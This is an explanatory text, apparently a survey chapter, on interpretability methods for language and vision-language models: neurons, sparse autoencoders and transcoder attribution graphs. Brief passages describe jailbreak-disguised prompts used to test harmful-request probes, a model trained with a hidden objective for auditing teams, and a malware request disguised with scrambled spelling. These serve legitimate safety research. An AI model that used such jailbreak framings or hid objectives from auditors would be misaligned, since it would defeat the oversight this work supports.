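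The evidence about output vectors is weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each output vector by the output embeddings to get a ranking of words, then checked whether the top word was the next word in the passage that activated the neuron most. The two matched for at most 3.5% of the neurons in any layer, and for almost none in layers 1 to 10. Chance would give 0.0004%, so chance alone doesn't explain the matches, but for most neurons the top word doesn't predict the next word. It does so reliably for a few neurons. One in layer 15 promotes "part", which was the next word in 92% of its top 50 passages.

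Neurons also rarely act alone. A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, or roughly 400 to 2,000 at once. In at least 68% of examples, the word that received the highest score from the whole block wasn't the top word of any single neuron in it. This can happen if one neuron adds 3 to the score for "hill" and 2 to "lake", while another adds 3 to "boat" and 2 to "lake". "Lake" then has the highest total, 4, although it is neither neuron's top word.

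### A horse neuron in GPT-J

Schwettmann and colleagues used the key-value view to look for neurons that turn images into words. They studied the LiMBeR model that joins BEIT to GPT-J, where the projected image vectors had no meaningful nearest words. For each picture, they took the first noun in the model's caption, such as "horse", and gave every MLP neuron the score

g = Z · ∂y/∂Z

Z is the neuron's value at the image positions and y is the logit of the noun. The score is input times gradient, applied to a neuron instead of an input token. If Z is 3 and the gradient is 0.2, the score is 0.6, a rough estimate of how much setting the neuron to zero would lower the logit. A single backward pass gives the scores for every neuron in GPT-J.

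They then used GPT-J's unembedding matrix to decode the output vectors of the 100 highest-scoring neurons for each image into words. The best-known example, unit 2019 in layer 14, fires on parts of images that show horses, and its top words include "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". Most of the top-scoring neurons were in layers 5 to 10.

About half of the high-scoring neurons counted as interpretable under the researchers' rule, which required at least seven of a neuron's top ten words to be English dictionary words of three or more letters. This rule filters out fragments and symbols, but the words don't have to be related, so a neuron that promoted "horse", "tax" and eight other unrelated words would pass.

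A separate test used CLIPScore to measure how well the neurons' words matched the images. The words scored 23.43, almost as high as the model's own captions. But Schwettmann and colleagues seem to have used the best neuron for each image, and the best of many will score well partly by luck. When they paired neurons with random images, the score was still 21.74. The 1.7-point gap between the two neuron scores is better evidence of a match than the near-tie with the captions.

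Ablating up to 6,400 of the top-scoring neurons cut the probability of the noun by 80% on average, while ablating the same number of random neurons from the same layers had little effect. So the neurons with high scores do matter for the output.

These 6,400 units are 1.4% of GPT-J's neurons, but far too many to explain one by one. If they all had the same proportional effect, removing each one would lower the probability of "horse" by about 0.025%. The real effects are certainly unequal, and some neurons may compensate when others are missing. Still, the label "horse" could be entirely correct for unit 2019 and explain very little of why the model produced that word. Papers often present such results as a list of the five top neurons for a caption, which gives examples but doesn't explain the computation.

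The random units are also a weak control. High-scoring neurons tend to have large activations, so removing thousands of them might damage the model's output in general. A better control would remove neurons that scored equally high for a different object and check whether the model still produced "horse".

### Finding the neurons for one object

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, scored neurons without gradients in two newer VLMs, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. Their score is the neuron's direct contribution to the logit of a word t at the position where the model predicts it:

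s = activation × (row of W_U for t · output vector)

The neuron in the lake example would score 1.5 × 2 = 3 for "lake". For a photograph of a church in the snow, LLaVA's top neuron promoted "church", "churches" and the German "Kirche". Pan and colleagues report that the words promoted by their chosen neurons fit the noun better than the words promoted by neurons chosen by gradients. But a neuron can score highly only if its output vector raises the noun's logit, so this advantage is largely built into the method.

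In one example, adding random noise to the output vectors of five top neurons changed LLaVA's caption completely, sometimes to gibberish. Doing the same to five random neurons had no effect. The noise was probably much larger than the weights themselves, which may explain why changing five neurons was enough here, while thousands had to be ablated in GPT-J. An output vector also has no effect unless its neuron is active, and most of the randomly chosen neurons probably weren't.

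Pan and colleagues also edited the output vectors so that the neurons for one word would promote another. InstructBLIP had described a white cat sleeping in a tree. After an edit from "cat" to "computer", it produced "a white computer sleeping in a tree". The rest of the sentence still suits a cat, so the edited neurons seem to control which word the model chooses more than what it recognises in the picture.

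Sato and Takagi (2025), in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, tried to find neurons specific to one object. Researchers often call these knowledge neurons, a term that Damai Dai and colleagues had used for neurons that hold facts in text-only models. The study used MiniGPT-4, a VLM built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and selected neurons in two stages:

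1. Remove the object, such as a bear, from the picture with image-editing software. Keep the neurons whose activation on at least one image patch is much higher for the original picture than for the edited one.
2. Of these, keep the neurons whose activation times gradient for the word "bear" is above a second threshold.

The first stage is new and removes neurons that are active whether or not there is a bear. The second stage uses almost the same score as Schwettmann and colleagues did.

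Sato and Takagi compared this method with the two earlier ones by selecting the same number of neurons with each, adding noise to those neurons' activations at the image positions, and having the model write captions. They used 90 images, three for each of 30 objects. If the neurons are well chosen, the noise should remove the target object from captions without affecting captions of other objects.

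| Neurons selected by | Target object missing from its captions | Other objects still in theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Schwettmann and colleagues | 74.6% | 37.4% |
| Pan and colleagues | 37.2% | 73.5% |
| Sato and Takagi | 77.1% | 69.6% |

Adding noise to the neurons chosen by gradient alone suppresses the target almost as well as adding it to those from the two-stage method, but it also disrupts most other captions. For one picture, noise on the gradient-only "bear" neurons turned the model's caption into a long run of the letter R, while noise on the two-stage selection made the model describe "a large, dark-haired man" instead of a bear. This supports the suspicion that some of the 80% drop in GPT-J came from general damage.

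However, the comparison is unfair to Pan and colleagues. Their method mostly selected neurons in MiniGPT-4's last layer, and Sato and Takagi added noise only at the image positions. No attention block follows the last layer, so noise added there at image positions cannot affect the caption. The low suppression figure is therefore weak evidence of what these neurons do at the position where the model predicts a word.

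The two-stage method also had some advantages in the comparison, because Sato and Takagi set its thresholds by hand for each sample and used only pictures where removing the object had removed it from the caption. The noise was also extreme, with a scale of 40 to 120, whereas a difference in activation of about 1 or 2 was enough to pass the first stage. The results show that comparing a picture with an edited copy helps find more specific neurons, at least in this one model, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

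### Labelling neurons with a language model

Nobody can read the top passages of every neuron in a large model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a study from OpenAI, gave this work to GPT-4 and applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. The method has three steps:

1. Show GPT-4 some passages with the neuron's activation on each token, and ask for a short explanation of what the neuron fires for.
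2. Give GPT-4 only this explanation and ask it to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a passage.
3. Compare the predictions with the real activations. The score is essentially their correlation, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation.

Suppose the explanation is "horses" and the passage is "the horse drank water". GPT-4 predicts activations of 0, 10, 0 and 0, and the real ones are 0, 9, 1 and 0. The correlation is 0.99, so the explanation scores very high.

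Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had an explanation from GPT-4 that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI says that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and the method worked less well on larger models. Scores rose when GPT-4 thought of counterexamples and revised its explanations.

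High scores can also mislead. OpenAI says a score of 0.8 means that an explanation covers most of what a neuron does when it fires most strongly, which leaves its weaker activations unexplained. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) put GPT-4's explanations through two stricter tests. The first checked whether a neuron fires for every text that refers to the concept in its explanation and for no others. The second intervened on the neuron to check whether the model uses it to represent that concept. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates in the first test and showed little or no causal effect in the second.

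Results on newer models are only somewhat better. Ye and colleagues ran a similar test on a middle layer in each of two models. A language model explains a neuron and then predicts whether the neuron fires on new text. Because the prediction is only yes or no, the scores aren't comparable with OpenAI's.

| Neurons tested | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Only the ten strongest activations per token | 0.77 | 0.81 |
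| Neurons in a model with random weights | 0.68 | 0.66 |

The most important result is in the bottom row, where neurons in a model with random weights, which has learned nothing, score almost as well as Gemma's. This is possible because a random neuron can still respond consistently to particular words. A score of 0.71 therefore doesn't show that a neuron has a meaningful function. The second row suggests that strong activations are easier to explain than weak ones, which fits OpenAI's caveat.

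One of the researchers also looked at 50 of Gemma's neurons without knowing where they came from. For 36 of them, the top ten passages had no clear pattern. Another six responded to surface features such as a particular word, and eight to a broader concept. In the 2020 study, by contrast, students found a pattern for every neuron. That study used a different model and looser criteria. The students needed only three similar passages out of 25 and could name several patterns for the same neuron.

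### Neurons that respond to several things

On average, the students in 2020 found 3.6 patterns per neuron, some of which overlap. A neuron in layer 5 fired for text ending in "press", whether it meant pressing a button or journalists, and also for a sentence about news. But other neurons respond to things with no obvious connection. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues described a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

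A polysemantic neuron's explanation can get a fairly high score even if it covers only half of what the neuron does. Suppose the horse neuron from the scoring example also fires for banks. On a second passage, "the bank closed early", its real activations are 0, 8, 0 and 0, but GPT-4, given only the explanation "horses", predicts 0 for every word. The correlation across both passages is still 0.70. If the top passages all happen to be about horses, nobody will notice the second meaning.

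Ablation has a similar problem, because removing this neuron to suppress horses would also interfere with text about banks. That could be one reason adding noise to the "bear" neurons in MiniGPT-4 damaged captions of other objects. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so one neuron helps represent several of them.

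## Splitting activations into sparse features

If superposition is the reason neurons are polysemantic, each feature would be a direction in the hidden state, a particular combination of many numbers, and a single neuron wouldn't be the natural unit to study. Researchers train small networks called sparse autoencoders to find these directions without labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders have attracted a lot of work since 2023, but since 2025 researchers have disagreed about how useful they are.

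### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a model has hidden states of only two numbers but needs to represent three features: water, horses and banks. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

water = (1, 0), horse = (−0.5, 0.87), bank = (−0.5, −0.87)

To record a feature, the model adds that feature's direction to the hidden state. To check for it, a later layer takes the dot product of the hidden state with that direction and sets negative results to zero. If only water is present, the dot products are 1 for water and −0.5 for each of the others, so the later layer detects water at full strength and nothing else. If water and horses are both present, the hidden state is (0.5, 0.87), and both features come out at half strength. If all three are present, their directions cancel and the hidden state is (0, 0).

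This interference does little harm when features are rare. If each feature is present on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, only about 1% of the tokens with at least one feature have two or more. But each of the two numbers encodes more than one feature. The second is positive for horses and negative for banks, so a researcher who looked at it alone would find it polysemantic.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and other researchers trained small networks to do this kind of compression. The networks turned a list of features f into a shorter vector x and then tried to recover the list:

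x = W f, f′ = ReLU(Wᵀ x + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions, and the matrix WᵀW contains their overlaps. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calls it the interference matrix. In the example above, it has 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else. When features were common, the trained networks represented the most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the rest. As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them despite the interference. The idea that large language models do the same remains a hypothesis.

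### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes how active each feature is:

f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction d_i by that activation and adds up the results, along with a constant vector c:

x̂ = c + Σ_i f_i d_i

Training adjusts all of these vectors to minimise a loss with two terms, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, write as

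L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i ‖d_i‖

The first term penalises differences between the reconstruction and the original. The second penalises the total activation, so most features stay at zero for any given input. Without this penalty, the SAE could use every feature for every input, and there would be little reason for any of them to have a clear meaning. Multiplying each f_i by the length of d_i keeps training from lowering the penalty simply by making f_i small and d_i long.

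In an invented example, the hidden state is x = (2.9, 2.1, 0.1) and the dictionary has four features in three dimensions. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, each bias b_i is −0.2, and c is zero.

| Feature | Direction | Dot product with x | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | (1, 0, 0) | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Cabin | (0, 1, 0) | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Night | (0, 0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 |
| Boat | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 0.06 | 0 |

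The SAE reconstructs the hidden state as 2.7 × lake + 1.9 × cabin, or (2.7, 1.9, 0). The squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.09. Researchers add the names in the first column after training the SAE, by looking at the inputs that activate each feature, as they do for neurons.

Both activations in the example are slightly too low, because the bias that keeps weak features at zero also reduces the strong ones. The penalty on total activation also lowers them. The TopK variant, which OpenAI researchers studied in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), avoids the penalty by keeping the K largest activations and setting the rest to zero. With K = 2 and no bias, the example becomes 2.9 × lake + 2.1 × cabin, and the squared error falls to 0.01. The disadvantage is that a simple input gets as many features as a complicated one. Another variant, JumpReLU, gives each feature its own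 threshold. Activations above the threshold pass through unchanged, and the rest become zero.

### Dead features and unexplained variance

Training often leaves some features that never activate. The OpenAI researchers count a feature as dead if it stays at zero for 10 million tokens. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces the problem to activations that share a large average component. If this component is much larger than the differences between inputs, a feature's dot product hardly changes from one input to the next, so the same K features are selected every time. In the extreme case, an SAE with 8,192 features and K = 64 would have 99.2% dead features (1 − 64/8,192).

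OpenAI removed almost all dead features with an extra loss term that trains them to reconstruct what the live features miss. But in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on synthetic data, dead features became more common when only about 15 features were active per input, even with a similar loss term, though many of them still activated occasionally.

Another standard measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, define as

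FVU = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² / mean of ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation over the dataset. If an SAE had an average squared error of 0.09, and always guessing the average activation gave an error of 4.5, the unexplained fraction would be 2%. Even when this fraction is small, the missing part may still matter to the model. To measure how much it matters, researchers replace the original activation with the reconstruction and check how much worse the model's next-token predictions become.

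Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that an SAE has learned the right features. On synthetic data with known features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features.

### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Early SAE work used small models, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a large one. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model, which was then in commercial use. They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the model.

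| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Live features (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11.7 million |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. Each dictionary explained at least 65% of the variance. The largest dictionary was eight times the size of the middle one but had only about four times as many live features.

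One feature in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was the most active feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in every language tested. Another feature fires on errors in computer code, such as the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, or division by zero. It does not fire on the same typo in an English sentence.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature also fired on pictures of the bridge, even though Templeton and colleagues had trained the SAEs only on text. The visual processing happens in Claude 3 Sonnet, which accepts images. The result suggests that the model represents pictures and mentions of the bridge along similar directions, much as the Spider-Man neuron in CLIP responds to both images and text. But the evidence comes from selected examples, which don't show how many of the millions of features work across text and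 images.

The features seem to be more than copies of neurons. For 82% of those tested in the smallest dictionary, no neuron in an earlier layer had a correlation with the feature above 0.3. Templeton and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus explain 100 random features and 100 random neurons and then predict their activations, and its predictions were considerably better for the features. As with neurons, the interpretations fit strong activations better than weak ones. It was hard to test whether a feature fires every time its concept appears, because that requires a fair sample of texts about the concept.

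### Steering by raising a feature

To check what a feature does, researchers can raise or lower it and let the model continue. This is called steering. If f_i is a feature's current activation and t is the target value, the new activation is

x′ = x + (t − f_i) d_i

In the invented example, raising "boat" from 0 to 5 adds 5 × (0.6, −0.8, 0) to the hidden state, which becomes (5.9, −1.9, 0.1). When the encoder is run on the new state, "lake" has also risen from 2.7 to 5.7 and "cabin" has dropped to 0. Such side effects are hard to avoid because features overlap.

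When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Raising the code error feature to three times its maximum made the model output an error message for correct code. A third feature responds to functions that add numbers. With that feature at five times its maximum, the model gave 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

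These are causal tests, so they are stronger evidence than a list of texts that activate the feature. The addition example is especially convincing, because general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce the correct sum. But the model never reaches activations this large by itself, so the experiments show what these directions can make it do, but not how much they matter at normal strength. McDougall and colleagues still list a comparison with ordinary steering vectors as an open problem. Researchers can make such a vector without an SAE, for example by subtracting the average hidden state for one set of texts from the average for another.

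### Twenty concepts for the word "dog"

An SAE is meant to cover everything a model represents. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues, 2024) uses a much smaller dictionary for VLMs, one that covers a single word. The paper's main model, DePALM, is built much like MAGMA. A frozen CLIP encoder and a trained connector turn each image into 10 visual tokens for OPT-6.7B, a frozen language model with 32 layers.

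For the word "dog", the method works as follows:

1. Collect the COCO images for which both the model's caption and a human caption contain "dog".
2. For each image, save the hidden state from which the model outputs "dog", and make these states the columns of a matrix Z.
3. Find a matrix U of 20 concept directions and a matrix V of activations so that UV is close to Z.
4. Describe each concept by the five images that activate it most and by the words that the unembedding matrix gives for its direction.

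The third step uses semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation. It minimises

‖Z − UV‖² + λ Σ V, with every entry of V at least 0

The second term keeps V sparse, as in an SAE. Ordinary nonnegative factorisation would also require Z and U to be nonnegative, but hidden states have negative entries. There is no encoder, so finding the concepts in a new image means solving the same problem for V with U held fixed.

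The concepts for "dog" included black dogs, brown dogs, long hair, puppies, dogs at play and hot dogs. For one test photograph, the three most active concepts were long hair, small size and black-and-white colouring. Parekh and colleagues measured how well the words for the most active concept matched new images using CLIPScore, where 1 is a high score. As a simple alternative, they built a dictionary from the hidden states in Z with the largest norms and matched each new image to its nearest entry.

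| Word | Random words | Simple alternative | Factorisation | Human captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Bus | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Train | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Cat | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

The factorisation clearly beat random words but didn't always beat the simple alternative. Its larger advantage was that its concepts' word lists overlapped less. On average, 9 to 18% of one concept's words also appeared in another concept's list, compared with 37 to 62% for the simple alternative.

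Parekh and colleagues took these hidden states from layer 31, the last they could use before the unembedding matrix, when the model was about to output "dog", so it is unsurprising that the words relate to dogs. In early layers, the words matched the images no better than random words did, and the match improved noticeably only between layers 20 and 25. They wanted to describe the hidden states rather than explain the output, and they didn't test whether removing the "puppy" concept would change a caption.

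### Sparse autoencoders for images and text

Later studies applied SAEs to VLMs without choosing a word first. *Line of Sight* (2025) describes SAEs trained on an open VLM, using 1.5 billion tokens from a mixture of image and text positions. The dictionary had about 32,000 features, eight times the number of dimensions, and an average of five were active per token. A person can easily read a description made of five features, but it is likely to leave out more than one made of hundreds. The researchers balanced images and text because the features an SAE learns depend heavily on its training data.

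*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compared the features that LLaVA-1.5 uses for a picture and for text about the same thing. For each class of object, the researchers took the 1% of features that responded most to images and the 1% that responded most to text. The two groups overlapped for most classes, though the researchers describe this part of their work as preliminary. Features that respond to almost everything would appear in both groups, so interpreting the overlap would also require comparing mismatched classes, such as images of dogs with text about buses.

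Most researchers don't need to train their own SAEs. McDougall and colleagues released a large set for the Gemma 3 family, in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the set covers both the original and the chat version of each size. Every layer has SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Each of these has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 features, at two levels of sparsity, which makes 12 SAEs per layer, or 408 for one version of the 34-layer model with 4 billion parameters. Four layers of each model have SAEs in more settings, with up to a million features for the residual stream. Google DeepMind suggests that most users start with SAEs that have 262,000 features, 30 to 60 of which are active at a time.

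The SAEs use the JumpReLU design, with an added penalty that eliminated features active on more than 10% of tokens. In automated tests, features that activate often were slightly harder to explain than rare ones. But McDougall and colleagues warn that researchers don't agree on any reliable measure of an SAE's quality.

These SAEs are also limited for VLM research because Google DeepMind trained them on text. The Golden Gate Bridge result suggests that some text features will also respond to images, but the SAEs may miss visual details that captions rarely mention, such as textures or positions. Before using the SAEs to explain Gemma 3's answer about a picture, a researcher should measure how much of the variance in visual token activations they leave unexplained.

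### Features that split, merge or change between runs

When researchers train an SAE with a larger dictionary, the original features often split. A single feature for lakes might become separate features for mountain lakes, frozen lakes and lakes in paintings. Each of these may be reasonable, but the number of features then depends on the dictionary size the researcher chooses. Researchers once hoped that SAEs would find the concepts a model actually uses, in which case a larger dictionary should mostly add concepts that a smaller one had missed. Larger dictionaries do also contain features that smaller ones miss entirely. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is, the larger the dictionary has to be to include a feature for it.

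The sparsity penalty can also merge features that ought to be separate. Suppose a hidden state is (1, 1, 0), with a lake and a cabin both present at strength 1. Two separate features reconstruct it with a total activation of 2, while a single "lake with cabin" feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) reconstructs it with an activation of only 1.41. If lakes and cabins often appear together, the penalty favours the merged feature, even if the model represents them separately.

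A similar problem, feature absorption, leaves gaps in general features. If a dictionary has a feature for Lake Geneva whose direction already includes "lake", the general lake feature can stay at zero when the text mentions Lake Geneva. Anyone using the general feature to find every mention of a lake would miss some. Google DeepMind therefore trained its Gemma 3 SAEs with a version of the Matryoshka method, in which smaller groups of features at the start of the dictionary must also reconstruct the activation on their own. This encourages those features to stay general and reduces absorption.

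Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose raised another objection in *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. Some of this variation between training runs may be harmless, if each run captures a different part of a larger set of real features. But a feature from one run shouldn't count as a basic unit of the model until someone has checked whether it appears in other runs. Gemma Scope 2 makes this easier to check by including SAEs trained from extra random starting points for some settings.

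### Linear probes did better at detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help with the practical task of detecting harmful user requests. They compared probes on the hidden state with probes on SAE features, using the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2.

The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some were disguised with jailbreaks, texts meant to get around a model's safety training. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, including jailbreaks and harmless prompts that looked harmful in ways not found in the training set. The researchers expected the SAE probes to do well on this test because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

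On the unfamiliar prompts, an ordinary linear probe did better than probes on SAE features, with an AUROC above 0.999. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Probes on a single SAE feature did much worse and couldn't fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompts but worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap with the linear probe.

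Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the hidden states. For the standard SAEs, this lowered the score by only 0.0018 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The SAEs had therefore lost some of the information needed for the task.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made basic SAE research a lower priority after this result and several others, including disappointing attempts to use SAEs for steering and for removing knowledge from models. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about probing in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, although two of them also worked on the Google DeepMind study. SAE probes did best on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of other methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers write that SAEs repeatedly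 looked promising until they found a strong enough alternative.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that even a perfect SAE might not have done better in this comparison. He thinks the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether the SAE found the right ones. The model's own concept of harm may also differ from the one in the labels, which a linear probe can fit directly. This is a good objection to the result for probes on a few features, but it doesn't explain why the probe did worse on the reconstructions, where it could use every dimension.

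### Are SAEs better for discovery?

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile the results. They argue that SAEs may be a poor choice for acting on known concepts, such as harmful intent, but are especially good at revealing concepts nobody had thought to look for. A linear probe can't do this because its labels are fixed in advance.

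Smith and colleagues found an example in their own experiment. While comparing SAE features, they noticed that one of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. All the harmful prompts in their data were instructions rather than questions, so a probe could have scored well without detecting harm. They corrected this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. The SAEs therefore helped improve the linear probes, which outperformed them in that comparison.

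But other methods might have found the same problem. Kantamneni and colleagues also detected accidental patterns with an ordinary linear probe, by looking at the texts it scored highest. Marks mentions another case, in which Anthropic's researchers trained a hidden objective into a model and had teams look for it. SAEs seemed useful at first, but searching the training data by meaning turned out to be a good alternative.

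So the distinction fits the negative results, and SAEs do seem to work best for discovery. The evidence that they discover more than methods that need less compute is much weaker. A fair test would give several teams the same model and the same amount of time, then count the real problems each team found. It should also include the compute used to train the SAEs, unless a free set already exists for the model. SAEs may have a bigger advantage where researchers can't search the training data, or where a problem doesn't show up in the model's answers.

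Marks thinks discovery accounts for only about 35% of the value of interpretability. He is more interested in cases where researchers know about an unwanted concept but have no data that isolates it. In one experiment, a classifier was trained to identify people's professions from short biographies in which profession and gender always went together. Marks and colleagues removed the SAE features that people judged to be about gender, without needing examples that separated gender from profession. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks says this makes him less confident that the method will succeed on harder cases, where there may be no such words to delete.

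## Tracing computation from input to output with transcoders

Even a perfect sparse autoencoder (SAE) would show only which features a hidden state contains. If a "lake" feature is active at layer 20, the SAE doesn't show which earlier features activated it or how it affects the output. Transcoders, which approximate a model's MLP blocks, let researchers follow features from one layer to the next.

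### How a transcoder replaces an MLP block

An SAE takes in a vector and tries to reproduce that same vector. A transcoder takes in the vector that enters an MLP block and tries to reproduce the vector that comes out. In the version that Yang and colleagues used to study Gemma 3 in February 2026, it computes

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc))

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

As in an SAE, each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The matching row of W_enc is the feature's encoder vector, and the matching column of W_dec is its decoder vector. Training minimises the squared difference between TC(x) and the real output, MLP(x).

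An MLP block has almost the same structure as a transcoder, with keys in place of encoder vectors and values in place of decoder vectors, but the transcoder is much wider and sparser. Each MLP block in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 has 10,240 neurons. With the settings Yang and colleagues chose, its transcoder would have 163,840 features, of which at most 48 are active for any token.

Transcoders make tracing easier because they remove a non-linear step. If one SAE is placed before an MLP block and another after it, the effect of a "water" feature in the first on a "lake" feature in the second has to pass through the block's non-linear functions, so it depends on everything else that is active. A transcoder replaces the block with features that read from its input and write to its output, so their effects don't have to pass through the block. Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda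 used this property to trace circuits in language models in 2024.

### Building an attribution graph

After transcoders replace the MLP blocks, two non-linear steps remain: the softmax that produces the attention weights, and layer normalisation, which divides a hidden state by a measure of its size. Researchers freeze both steps by recording the attention weights and the normalisation divisors for one prompt and then treating them as constants. If normalisation divided a hidden state by 10 in the original run, researchers keep dividing by 10, even when they calculate what one feature contributes by itself.

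With these values frozen, only multiplication and addition lie between one feature's output and the next feature's input. A researcher can therefore split a feature's input exactly into contributions from earlier features. However, the result applies only to a single prompt, because attention patterns differ between prompts.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a study from Anthropic, call the result an attribution graph. They build it roughly as follows:

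1. Run the original model on the prompt and save its attention patterns, normalisation factors and MLP outputs, along with the transcoder features' activations.
2. For each MLP block and position, calculate the transcoder's error, e(x) = MLP(x) − TC(x), and add it back as a fixed vector. The rewritten computation now gives exactly the original output.
3. Make a node for each input embedding, each active feature at its layer and position, each error vector and each likely output token.
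4. Calculate an edge from every earlier node to every feature and output node it can influence.
5. Remove the nodes and edges that matter least to the output.

The strength of the edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A = a · w, where w = d_sᵀ J e_t

Here a is the activation of the source, d_s is its decoder vector and e_t is the target's encoder vector. J is a matrix called the Jacobian. It describes how a vector added at the source's layer and position changes by the time it reaches the target. If the vector simply stays in the residual stream, J is the identity matrix. If an attention head moves it to another position, J is the frozen attention weight times the head's W_O W_V. When there are several routes, J is the sum over all of them. (Frozen normalisation multiplies these by constants.)

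In an invented example with two-number hidden states, a "water" feature is active at one of the visual tokens, with a = 2 and d = (1, 0.5). The target is a "say lake" feature at the last position, with encoder vector (1, 2). One attention head gives the visual token 50% of the last position's attention and copies its vector unchanged, so J is half the identity matrix. The weight is

w = 0.5 × (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2) = 1

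and the edge is A = 2 × 1 = 2.

The third node is an error node. It represents the part of an MLP block's output that an earlier transcoder at the last position missed. This error is the vector (0.2, 0.4), which reaches the target through the residual stream. The error vector replaces a · d, so its edge is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1. If the target has no other inputs, its activation is 2 + 1 = 3.

So two thirds of "say lake" comes from the water in the picture, and the remaining third comes from something the transcoder failed to capture. An error node has no incoming edges and no interpretation, so the trace ends there. Error nodes can make a whole graph useless. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, to write malware, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refused, but almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were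 error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

A short prompt can still produce millions of edges, so the last step is necessary. To rank the nodes, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of each node's incoming edges and convert the edges into shares that add up to 1. They then multiply the shares along each path from a node to the output and add the results to get the node's total influence. In the example, "water" has a share of 2/3 in "say lake". If "say lake" has a share of 0.6 in the output "lake", the influence of "water" along this path is 0.4. By default, they keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence and remove roughly nine tenths of the nodes. For one prompt, this left 55 nodes, while a looser setting left 236.

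### Features that write to several layers

The transcoders described so far are per-layer transcoders, which imitate one MLP block each. Anthropic prefers cross-layer transcoders. Their features also read from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The prediction for the MLP block at layer ℓ is then

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} z_k

where z_k contains the features that read from layer k.

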